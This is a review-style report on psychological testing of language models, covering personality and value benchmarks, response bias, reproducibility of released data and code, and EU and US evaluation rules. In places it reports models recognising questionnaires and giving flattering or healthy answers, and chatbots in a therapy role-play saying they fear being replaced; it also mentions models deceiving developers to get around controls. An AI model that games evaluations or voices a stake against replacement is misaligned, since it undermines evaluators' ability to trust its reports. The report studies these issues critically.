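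These scales help only if researchers act on the results. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon 7B Instruct from their validity analysis, but later suggested that instruction tuning might have amplified traits such as fears and obsessiveness in the Falcon family. A tendency to answer "true" is a simpler explanation, because most statements on those trait scales raise the score when answered "true".

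Neither inconsistency scale would catch a model that consistently describes an admirable character. The MMPI has a lie scale and a defensiveness scale to detect this. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 67 and 64 on these scales, compared with 54 and 51 for the base model, which fits the finding that training makes models describe themselves more favourably. An auditor could check whether the two scales work on models by telling a model to make the best possible impression, as Okada and colleagues did with the Big Five, and seeing whether the scores rise.

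To measure behaviour, Vasiliuk and colleagues used two sets of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Models with higher defensiveness scores wrote longer answers (rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81). On one of the sets, models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the request was polite, impatient or rude (0.78). The reported p-values imply a sample of only about 11 models. With 18 scales, two outcomes and two sets of questions, there are 72 possible correlations, so a few strong ones could arise by chance. Long answers also aren't a sign of any clinical condition, and the researchers acknowledge that no definitive standard exists for how a model should respond to such a test.

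### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told each chatbot that it was a psychotherapy client and asked it questions about early experiences, relationships, failure and the future, taken from a list written for human therapists. The "therapist" offered reassurance and told the chatbot it could trust them. The researchers then gave the models more than 20 questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety, depression, autism and shame. A July 2026 version of the paper added experiments, bringing the total to 525 sessions.

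ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described their initial training as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety testing as betrayal, and said they feared being replaced. The prompts did not contain this story. Claude repeatedly declined the role, said it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user.

The themes were fairly robust. Removing the earlier conversation made little difference to how often they appeared (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.41). When the researchers banned certain words, the models used 93 per cent fewer explicit training terms but expressed similar ideas in other words. The themes also appeared when the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review.

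The clinical scores were much less robust. The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety scale scored from 0 to 21. In people, the usual threshold is 10 for moderate anxiety and 15 for severe anxiety. The table shows some scores for models in the client role.

| Model | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |

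ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, much like the OpenAI models in O'Malley's study. Gemini often recognised it too but still reported symptoms, so a model that recognises a test doesn't always give healthy answers.

The therapist's manner affected scores even more. GAD-7 scores were in the moderate or severe range in 80 per cent of sessions with a warm therapist and 96 per cent with a cognitive-therapy style, but in none with a therapist who was neutral or set firm boundaries. An auditor could therefore produce or avoid moderate to severe anxiety scores in the same models by changing the therapist's style.

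The preprint's full title includes the phrase "Reveal Internal Conflict in Frontier Models", but Khadangi and colleagues claim less in the July 2026 text. They use "alignment conflict schema" for a recurring pattern in the models' output and say that it implies nothing about consciousness, suffering or a specific internal representation.

The transcripts show that some models readily tell this story and repeat it in new sessions. Role-play could explain much of this. A therapy client usually talks about a difficult past, and a chatbot has only its training to talk about. Published writing about AI also contains plenty of material on harsh training and replacement. In a performance review, people are also expected to discuss evaluation and constraints, so finding the same themes there is weaker evidence of a lasting internal conflict than it may seem.

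The results matter for safety under either explanation. A chatbot that tells a vulnerable person it feels punished and ashamed could encourage that person to worry about the chatbot or depend on it. An auditor can run supportive conversations and count such statements without giving the chatbot an anxiety score.

### Scenarios instead of self-descriptions

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test that asks models for advice instead of asking them to describe themselves. GPT-4 expanded the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then combined these with everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge to produce 8,000 questions.

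One question, for example, was developed from an item about being outgoing. A user who takes walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four possible replies reflect high extraversion, such as inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, and two reflect low extraversion, such as walking alone. The model's score is the probability it gives to the high-extraversion replies, averaged over two orders of the options.

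Across eight models, TRAIT's format had clear practical advantages over the BFI's. When the models could answer freely, they refused 54 per cent of the BFI items but only 3 per cent of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Changing the order of the options changed 62 per cent of the answers on the BFI and 34 per cent on TRAIT, but paraphrasing changed about a quarter of the answers on both.

The evidence of validity is weaker. Two psychology professionals judged whether the replies in a sample of 200 items showed a high or low level of the trait, and were right 97.5 per cent of the time. This shows that the replies express the intended traits, but also that the traits are easy to recognise, so a model could choose the replies people admire. In another check, the researchers told models to have high or low levels of a trait. TRAIT scores moved in the right direction more often than BFI scores did, but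 this check again depends on a prompt that names the trait.

TRAIT also allows a check of consistency, because it presents each description in five situations. For agreeableness, the models split their replies three to two in 52 per cent of cases. Five coin tosses would split three to two 62.5 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that people's behaviour also depends on the situation, but an auditor would still need to test many situations before drawing a conclusion about agreeableness.

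The test did help to show which stage of training changed the model's profile. Agreeableness rose by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale when the base model, Llama 2 7B, was trained on examples of instructions and replies. Further training on people's or models' preferences between replies added only 0.6 points. At least in this model family, the more agreeable profile came mainly from the examples, though some of the change may reflect the base model's difficulty with the format.

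Lee and colleagues didn't test whether TRAIT scores predict what models write in open-ended replies or long conversations. Choosing between pieces of advice is closer to a chatbot's work than rating its own personality, but a model that prefers one of four prepared replies might write something different when it has no options to choose from. TRAIT also measures eight traits taken from human psychology, so it doesn't meet Sühr and colleagues' demand for tests that start from how models differ.

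### Stable rankings of cultural values

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measures values instead of personality. In each of its 224 scenarios, a model chooses between two acceptable actions. One might be more secular and the other more religious, or one might favour obedience and the other personal freedom. The scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, eight specific values and four roles, in which the model advises, acts as an agent, chooses for somebody or judges somebody's behaviour. The score is the share of secular or freedom-oriented choices.

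The researchers tested 20 models and asked whether their ranking stayed the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if they are identical. Chance agreement depends on the number of rankings m, so it helps to convert W into the average correlation between pairs of rankings:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

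A W of 0.51 means an average correlation of 0.35 with four rankings, but only 0.02 with two.

Agreement was better than chance for all four factors. The top and bottom places were fairly stable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role. But models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places, and the Russian model T-lite was 19th in one role and 4th in another. The absolute scores also changed. The average share was 0.80 when models judged somebody's behaviour and 0.57 when they acted as agents.

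Rankings can also be stable because models have a consistent bias towards the first or second option. Didenko and colleagues could identify the secular or freedom-oriented option in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them (91.5 per cent). They kept the order fixed in the main experiment. If one model picked the second option 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, whatever the options said, the first model would score about 0.58 on these items and the second 0.42. The first would stay ahead in every role, topic and language. The researchers recognise this danger and plan to repeat the test with the options reversed. They found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but its details are missing from their records.

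GYROval has no human comparison group and no outside measure of behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite discouraging results from other tests of values. In STONIC, an earlier benchmark, the median rank correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its written responses to situations was 0.04. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task.

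### Inferring a disposition from many controlled choices

Researchers can infer a disposition from the pattern of answers to thousands of systematically varied stimuli, instead of writing items about a trait. Kriegmair and Wulff, for example, used ratings of more than 100,000 words. Language models suit this method because they can answer far more questions than a person would tolerate.

Gambles show how it can separate a disposition from a response bias. A researcher could offer a model thousands of pairs of gambles, randomly varying the average payoff, the risk and which gamble comes first, and then fit

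log(P / (1 − P)) = c + d × (difference in average payoff) + r × (difference in risk)

where P is the probability of choosing the first gamble, and each difference is the first gamble's value minus the second's. A habit of choosing the first option affects c, and a dislike of risk makes r negative. Because the order is random, the researcher can estimate the two separately for a single model, without comparing it with others or asking whether it is cautious.

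New stimuli add more information than repeated questions. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which asking each question 20 times instead of once raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. But even a precise estimate of r describes only how the model chooses between gambles. An auditor would still have to show that the estimate predicts, for example, how much risk the model takes when it manages somebody's money.

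### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Ordinary AI benchmarks use no psychological vocabulary, but a benchmark for "reasoning" or "medical knowledge" also needs evidence that it measures what it is named for. A model can answer correctly because it reasons well, remembers the question, or relies on a superficial association. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that a single accuracy score hides these differences. They cite research by Griot and colleagues on medical models that do well on benchmarks but have trouble recognising when none of the available answers is right, which would be a worrying weakness in a doctor.

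Response bias affects these tests as well. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues with 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent. A benchmark with many correct answers at A would overstate what this model knows. Didenko and colleagues also cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that rankings of models agreed poorly across differently worded prompts on 10 of 25 benchmark tasks (Kendall's W below 0.55). Of the 14 tests of models' values or culture that Didenko and colleagues reviewed, only three had published statistics on whether the results were repeatable.

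Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose replacing the single score with a profile they call a Machine Mindprint. It has eight dimensions:

- calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy
- source integrity, or keeping evidence apart from invention
- resistance to suggestion and social pressure
- stability across contexts
- appropriate emotional expression
- correct use of tools
- changes over time
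- statistical signs that a text is invented

An auditor would vary the wording, the order of the evidence, the emotional tone and the user's apparent authority, and record how the model's behaviour changes. Each profile of that behaviour would state the model version, the settings, the date and the margin of error.

For invented answers, they borrow signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two situations from the willingness to respond. If H is the share of answerable questions that a model tries to answer and F the share of unanswerable ones, the standard measures are

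sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that tries to answer 84 per cent of answerable questions and 16 per cent of unanswerable ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. Another that tries 98 and 50 per cent also has a sensitivity of about 2, but its criterion is −1. The second model invents answers about three times as often, although it is just as good at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its developer might reduce the inventions by making it more cautious, at the cost of more refusals to answerable questions.

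This is a more useful description than a trait such as "honest", because each number comes from behaviour that an auditor can observe. The profile is still only a proposal. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin present no test data to show that the eight dimensions are separate, that the scores are reliable or that they predict failures in use. One dimension, change over time, consists of changes in the other seven, so it may not belong in the profile as an eighth dimension. The authors accept that every dimension needs its own validation, and warn that a test of sycophancy might measure politeness instead.

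## What released data and code let outsiders check

If only the developer can check an audit result, everyone else has to trust the developer. The data and code from the 18-model study are online, so outsiders can check some of its claims. How much they can check depends on what they want to do.

| Check | What an outsider needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the published statistics | The stored answers, the scoring key and the analysis code | Mistakes in calculating or copying, and results that depend on one choice of analysis |
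| Repeating the tests on the same models | The same models, prompts and settings, and similar software | Mistakes in collecting the answers |
| Testing a new model | Access to that model, the prompts and a suitable way to record its answers | Whether the findings hold beyond the original 18 models |

### What the 18-model team released

The code is in a repository named personality_in_llms, under Google DeepMind's account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Serapio-García and colleagues released version 1.0.0 in May 2025, seven months before the journal article. The repository contains:

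- notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, for the statistical analyses
- scripts that collect answers from OpenAI's models and from models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models
- stored test sessions, the input for most of the experiments
- some of the data behind the figures
- a copy of the program that administers the tests

That program is *PsyBORGS*, short for Psychometric Benchmark of Racism, Generalization, and Stereotyping. Its developers built it to measure models' social bias with established surveys, and the team that tested 18 models used it for personality tests. Anyone repeating the study should use the copy in the repository, because a newer version, if one exists, might build the prompts differently.

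The rest of the data is in a public bucket, a folder on Google's cloud service. According to the preprint, it includes the test scores and the text that the models wrote. The 18 models gave about 9.4 million answers in the main experiment (18 × 523,750). The repository is only 438 kilobytes, far too small to hold them, so an outsider also needs the bucket. The code has a permanent identifier from Zenodo, a research archive, but the bucket is less secure as a long-term record because its owner can change or delete the files.

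The released software is under the Apache 2.0 licence and the other material under CC BY 4.0, so a commercial auditor can use and adapt both if it follows conditions such as giving credit. The journal article's licence forbids commercial use and adaptation.

Outsiders can also check comparisons with people. The items of the IPIP-NEO, the study's 300-item inventory, are in the public domain. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) uses a public dataset of 307,313 people's answers to the inventory, collected between 2001 and 2011.

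### Recalculating the published statistics

Recalculating a paper's results from its released data and code is the easiest check, because it needs no access to any model. It is also useful because papers don't always give enough detail to show how the researchers got their numbers.

McDonald's omega, one of the study's three reliability indices, is an example. The formula that Serapio-García and colleagues print in the preprint contains the term

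1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the total test score and the standardised total test score. Standardising a score only shifts and rescales it, so this correlation is always 1 and the formula divides by zero. The published omegas must therefore come from a different formula. They probably come from a package in the statistical language R, because the analysis software includes a tool for running R from Python. An outsider can settle the question by reading the code.

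Released data can also resolve inconsistencies within a paper. Besides the conflicting gaps for Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, the preprint gives Llama 2-Chat 70B's average convergent correlation as 0.82 in one place and 0.80 in another. Its summary lists 56,250 responses per model in the social media task, while the text mentions up to 1.125 million updates. Both could be right if each response contained 20 updates, which anyone could check in the files.

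Most of these checks require the answers to individual items, not just trait scores. Cronbach's alpha, for example, depends on the variance of each item. With the item answers, outsiders could also go beyond the published analysis by averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately for each persona, to see whether the habit of agreeing changes with the wording of the prompt. They could also recalculate the margins of error, treating 50 biographies as the respondents instead of 1,250 profiles.

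It is slightly unclear whether the repository contains everything needed for this. According to its introduction, it contains "all the code necessary to verify the results", but according to the installation notes, it contains most of the code needed to reproduce them.

Recalculating the results can't reveal a mistake in how the researchers collected the answers. If a script had attached the label "very accurate" to 1 instead of 5, the results would be wrong even if every later calculation were correct. To find such a mistake, somebody has to read the script or run the tests again.

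### Repeating the tests on the same models

Ten of the 18 models are open and come from the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families. Serapio-García and colleagues chose them partly so that others could repeat the work. Three are OpenAI models that outsiders can use only through the company's interface. The other five are versions of PaLM, whose weights Google never released, and the repository has no scripts for them.

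Some of the best results came from the missing PaLM models. Flan-PaLM 540B had the largest gap between convergent and discriminant correlations, and three of the seven models that reached the required gap were versions of PaLM. Outsiders can recalculate the statistics for these three but can't collect their answers again.

To repeat a test on an OpenAI model, an outsider has to make sure the model is still the same one. Companies often offer a general name, such as "gpt-4o", and can change the model without changing the name. They may also offer dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. Serapio-García and colleagues published the names of the snapshots they used, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so others can request the same ones for as long as OpenAI provides them. However, the team says it doesn't know whether OpenAI had quantised the models, that is, stored their weights with fewer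 digits to save memory.

Repeated testing can't easily distinguish an unannounced update from ordinary instability. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) reports that models' answers had limited stability over time. If a hosted model's agreeableness score falls from 4.2 to 3.8 between January and June, the developer may have changed the model, or the model may give inconsistent answers. Testing a dated snapshot alongside the general model name would help, because a change in only one would suggest an update.

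Open models avoid this problem. An outsider can download the weights and confirm that the file is the same by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the published one. Running the model is harder, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The team ran the open models on a University of Cambridge computing service. Quantising the weights to half a byte per parameter would reduce them to 35 gigabytes, but the answers might then differ from those of the original.

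An outsider shouldn't expect every answer to match. If a model assigns a probability of 41 per cent to "4" and 40 per cent to "3", a small rounding difference between two computers can change which option is more likely. Such changes have little effect on trait scores. If 2 per cent of the answers moved by one point in the same direction, the average would change by 0.02 points.

Small changes can matter when a result is close to a limit. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct had a gap of exactly 0.40, the minimum the team required, so a drop of 0.01 would turn a pass into a fail. GPT-4o had a gap of 0.48 and could drop by 0.08 and still pass. Anyone repeating the study should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce it.

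### Testing a new model step by step

The newest of the original 18 models date from 2024, so an auditor would usually want to run the same procedure on a current one.

The auditor records the exact model version, the system prompt and the settings, then takes the prompts for 523,750 separate requests from the stored sessions.

These requests would take about 14.5 hours at ten per second, and their cost is manageable. A typical prompt has roughly 130 tokens, so the total would be about 68 million tokens, or $170 at $2.50 per million. A reasoning model that wrote 500 tokens before each answer would add about 262 million tokens, or $2,600 at $10 per million.

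Next, the auditor has to decide what counts as the model's answer, and is most likely to get stuck at this step. Serapio-García and colleagues either compared the probabilities of the options or restricted the output with a program called Outlines, but neither method can be used with many current models. Token probabilities were available for only 7 of the 25 models that Contreras tested in spring 2026. Restricting the output to a single number also prevents a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning first, so the auditor would be testing it in an unusual state.

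Contreras instead asked each question 30 times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the answers. For the seven models with available probabilities, these averages correlated at 0.999 with the expected score:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Repeated sampling is therefore a good substitute for hidden probabilities if the auditor wants an expected score. But the 18-model study recorded the most probable option, which can be quite different from the expected score. If a model gives 41 per cent to "4", 40 per cent to "3" and 19 per cent to "2", the most probable answer is 4, while the expected score is 3.22. An auditor who compared expected scores from repeated sampling with the published results would be comparing two kinds of score.

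Sampling is also inefficient for finding the most probable option when two options are close. If their probabilities are 41 and 40 per cent, the auditor would need about 32,000 samples of a single item to tell with reasonable confidence which is more probable. Sampling every item even 30 times would increase the number of requests to 15.7 million, which would take 18 days at ten per second. Setting the temperature to zero is much easier, if the interface allows it.

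Old software can also cause trouble. The scripts specify exact versions of several programs, including version 0.5.0.post1 of vLLM, which runs open models, and version 1.17.1 of OpenAI's software library. Both date from the first half of 2024. In one snapshot of the repository's records, an automatic program that proposes software updates had made 13 of the 15 requests to change the code. Fixed versions help an outsider repeat the original tests, but they may not support later models. The auditor would then have to update the software and check that it still builds the prompts and restricts the answers in the same way, for example by running an old open model with both versions and comparing the results.

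Once an auditor has the answers, the notebooks can calculate reliability and the correlations between questionnaires. For the comparison with social media posts, the team scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, an outside service to which a colleague had arranged research access. An auditor without that access could recalculate the correlations from stored scores, but would need another way to score posts by a new model.

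The full procedure would show how well the new model plays 50 characters. An auditor who wanted the model's own profile could leave out the biographies and give the 300 IPIP-NEO items with all 25 combinations of item instruction and answer format. That takes 7,500 requests, about a seventieth of the number in the full procedure, but it gives too few respondents for the study's validity statistics.

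### What critical studies released

The studies that cast doubt on personality tests for models are often open too. According to Han and colleagues, all the code and source data for *The Personality Illusion*, which compared models' self-reports with their behaviour, are public. The code for PERSIST, which reordered and reworded questionnaires, is also on GitHub. It is fair to check these studies as well, because a mistake in them could just as easily make a good test look bad.

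Contreras's release goes further than the 18-model team's because Contreras preregistered the study, publishing a dated plan of the methods and analyses before collecting data. The paper lists each departure from the plan. Contreras had planned to use a standard procedure called parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. That procedure gave 19, mostly small ones, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. The planned confirmatory analysis also fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.53 when the plan required 0.90. Someone with only the data could reproduce the five factors without learning that the planned procedure had given 19.

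Contreras also corrected a scoring mistake. Some items on each factor are scored in the opposite direction, and an early version of the analysis averaged all the items without reversing those ones. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones. A positive correlation that Contreras had reported between self-reported guardedness and behaviour disappeared after the correction, but the main conclusion stayed the same. The scoring code is public, so others can check the corrected version.

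This release is also easier to use on a new model. Running Contreras's 344 items, which include the Big Five Inventory, 30 times each takes 10,320 requests per model, about a fiftieth of the number in the 18-model study.

Even an open and carefully documented study can be hard to repeat. Contreras dropped three planned models because of access problems, and several others changed version, including Jamba, which went from 1.5 to 1.7. About 80 per cent of the answers from DeepSeek R1 came through DeepSeek's own service and the rest through Microsoft's. If the two companies ran the model with different settings, the combined score would not exactly describe the model as either company ran it.

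Timing can cause a similar problem. In the 56-model study, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, the researchers gave the proprietary models the personality inventory on 15 April 2026 and the risk tests on 27 May. If a provider updated a model in those six weeks, its two sets of results came from different versions. The 46 open models don't have this problem, because the researchers required them to have public weights so that they could run the models themselves.

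Researchers have reused parts of the 18-model study. Sühr and colleagues used its personas in their factor analysis, and Fitz and colleagues, who include two of the study's co-authors, used its adjectives to change models' behaviour. Contreras adapted its probability-based scoring. Their experiments differed from the study's, so their results don't confirm or refute its published statistics. The snapshot of the repository shows six forks (copies made by other users), but a fork doesn't show that anybody ran the code.

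### What outsiders can learn at each level of access

Public code is of limited use to someone who can't access the model. Auditors often distinguish black-box access, where they can only send prompts and read the replies, from white-box access, where they can also examine the model's weights and internal computations. Finer categories of access are helpful for psychological tests.

| What the outsider has | What the outsider can do |
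|---|---|
| Stored answers | Recalculate scores, reliability and response bias |
| A public interface | Ask new questions, change the wording and observe behaviour |
| An interface that shows probabilities | See how close the model came to giving another answer |
| The weights | Repeat a test on exactly the same model, and look for signs of traits in its activations |
| The developer's internal records | Learn which system prompts, training methods and unreleased versions exist |

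The proposed audits of models before release would be harder for outsiders to check, because outsiders normally can't use an unreleased model. A developer could run the public code on the new model and publish the answers. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores, but they would have to trust that the answers came from the right model and that the developer had published all of them.

Selective publication could noticeably change a reported score. Suppose a model's agreeableness scores across the 25 combinations of instruction and answer format are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest score will then be about 0.4 points above the average. A developer could publish only that score without falsifying anything. A rule that fixed the prompts beforehand and required developers to publish all the answers would prevent this, as would letting an outside auditor choose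 the wording at random.

Public code also doesn't reveal the system prompt of a finished product. An outsider who uses a developer's interface usually writes the system prompt or leaves it empty, while the chatbot on a company's website has one that the company wrote. The outsider could test the chatbot through the website, but at ten seconds per question the full procedure would take 60 days without a break. The outsider may also be unable to control the temperature or the model version there.

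Open access to models, data and code doesn't make a test valid. Anybody with the right hardware can download Llama 2 70B and try to reproduce its average correlation of 0.00 between the two personality inventories. Getting the same figure would confirm that the team reported its results correctly, but the scores still wouldn't measure the model's personality.

### Public and secret test items

An auditor also has to decide whether to publish the questions. If the items are public, outsiders can check whether the wording makes sense for a language model and whether the test balances forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. However, developers can also train models on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Some researchers reword the items to reduce this risk, as Bhandari and colleagues did in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025), but a model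 can often identify which answer looks good even when the wording is new.

Keeping test items secret makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also hides the test's faults. If 20 per cent of the items are reverse-keyed, a model with a response bias of 1.0 scores 0.6 points higher than it would on a balanced test. An outsider who sees only the final score can't detect this. An auditor could keep the items secret and still publish the share that are reverse-keyed and the average scores for reverse-keyed and other items.

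Test questions may also stop being secret the first time they are used, because an auditor who tests a model on the developer's computers sends the developer every question. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or use the questions, but outsiders can't easily verify that the developer complies. The auditor can avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers, but it needs the model's weights to do so.

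One compromise is to publish a random half of the items and keep the rest secret. If a model has learned answers to the published items, its scores on the two halves should differ. With 60 items in each half and a standard deviation of 1 between answers, the standard error of the difference is √(1/60 + 1/60), or about 0.18. Scores of 4.6 on the public half and 4.0 on the secret half would therefore differ by more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The comparison wouldn't detect a model that gives flattering answers to every personality question, because both scores would rise together.

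Another compromise is to publish the items after the test and write new ones for the next. The auditor can publish a checksum of the questionnaire beforehand so that outsiders can later confirm nobody changed it. The drawback is that the auditor has to check each new version against the old one. When Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of five emotional-intelligence tests, people's average score across all five hardly changed, but it rose by 24 percentage points on one of them. If an auditor made such a switch between two models, the second could appear better only because its test was easier.

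## What laws, auditors and developers use now

The main EU and US rules for advanced AI models do not require personality inventories or other psychological tests. Regulators and auditors mostly look at what a model can do and how it behaves when tested, although the Cambridge researchers hoped their method could inform regulation. A developer could still offer a psychological test as supporting evidence. The EU has said the most about what standard that evidence would have to meet.

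### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, began a year later.

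Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements, though they may show compliance in another way. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

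The Code asks developers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways, much like personality traits, but the Code's examples are more specific than the Big Five. They include discriminatory bias, inventing facts, disregarding the law, resisting changes to the model's goals and colluding with other AI models. An auditor who reported a model's agreeableness score would still have to show which of these tendencies the score helps to predict.

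The Code leaves developers some choice of method but sets standards for the evidence. The table compares these standards with findings on psychological questionnaires.

| Standard | What it means | Findings on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is correct for the test setting and free of faults in the method | Response bias explained 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between 56 models on a personality inventory |
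| External validity | The result indicates how the model behaves outside the test | Tests of sexism, racism and moral values did not predict the behaviour of 17 models |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Outsiders can recalculate many of the 18-model study's results |
| Adequate elicitation | The test brings out the relevant behaviour and limits deception by the model | GPT-4 described itself more favourably when it saw twenty questions at once |

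Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (how easily other organisations can use an evaluation) as standards for EU evaluations. A questionnaire can meet the standard of reproducibility more easily than either standard of validity. It is also portable, because it consists of a list of statements and a scoring key. These strengths do not make up for a failure to predict behaviour.

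The standard for elicitation was written mainly for tests of dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ways to meet it, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training. These help a model perform at its best, which is useful when the risk is that it can do more than it shows. But on a personality questionnaire, a model performing at its best may choose the most admirable answers.

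A questionnaire could be more useful for exploration. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in its outline of a safety framework based on the Code. If a new version of a model gave much more hostile answers than the old version, its developer could test the new one in realistic conversations.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must be accurate and robust, and perform consistently. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A company that sells a hiring chatbot will have to show how well it assesses applicants, which the chatbot's own score for conscientiousness doesn't measure.

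### Voluntary audits and state laws in the United States

Developers choose whether to give the US government access to new models before release. According to EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with several developers in May 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release review in June. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled an earlier signing event because he worried the order might reduce the US lead in AI.

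Outside audits are about to become more common. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

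Internal controls are a company's own procedures, such as rules about who has to approve a release. An auditor can check whether staff followed them without measuring anything about the model. If the standards also cover the model's behaviour, somebody will have to decide which tests to accept, and a personality inventory would need the same kind of validation as any other test.

California has gone further than the federal government in passing binding laws. Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it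 and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This criterion concerns the model's behaviour, so a low score on an honesty questionnaire would not be an incident.

Senate Bill 243, from the same year, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to use evidence-based methods for measuring such thoughts. These methods measure the psychology of the users, not of the chatbot. Psychologists have validated questionnaires about suicidal thoughts in people, so an operator can use one without assuming that it also works for a language model.

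### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST is developing voluntary guidance for evaluators. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2, by 31 March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Suppose a model answers the same 80 questions out of 100 correctly every time. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80 per cent. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error for that larger set is

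√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

so the model's generalised accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. Asking the same 100 questions again would not narrow this range, but asking new ones would.

The same reasoning applies to inventories. Suppose a model's answers to 60 agreeableness items have a standard deviation of 1 point. Their average then estimates the model's average across all the items psychologists could have written, with a standard error of 1/√60, or about 0.13 points. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested typically differed by about 0.1 points. Giving every model the same items removes some of this error from the comparison, but not the part caused by models reacting differently to particular items.

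NIST tested its approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It used generalised linear mixed models, which separate the sources of variation in the answers and estimate how difficult each item is. Psychometricians have long used similar techniques for exams, so official guidance on AI includes some of their statistical methods, though not their personality tests.

NIST has also started a programme to test models on data they can't have seen before. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will initially cover models that process both images and text. Unseen data prevents a model from memorising the right answers, but it doesn't prevent a model taking a personality test from recognising which answers are admirable.

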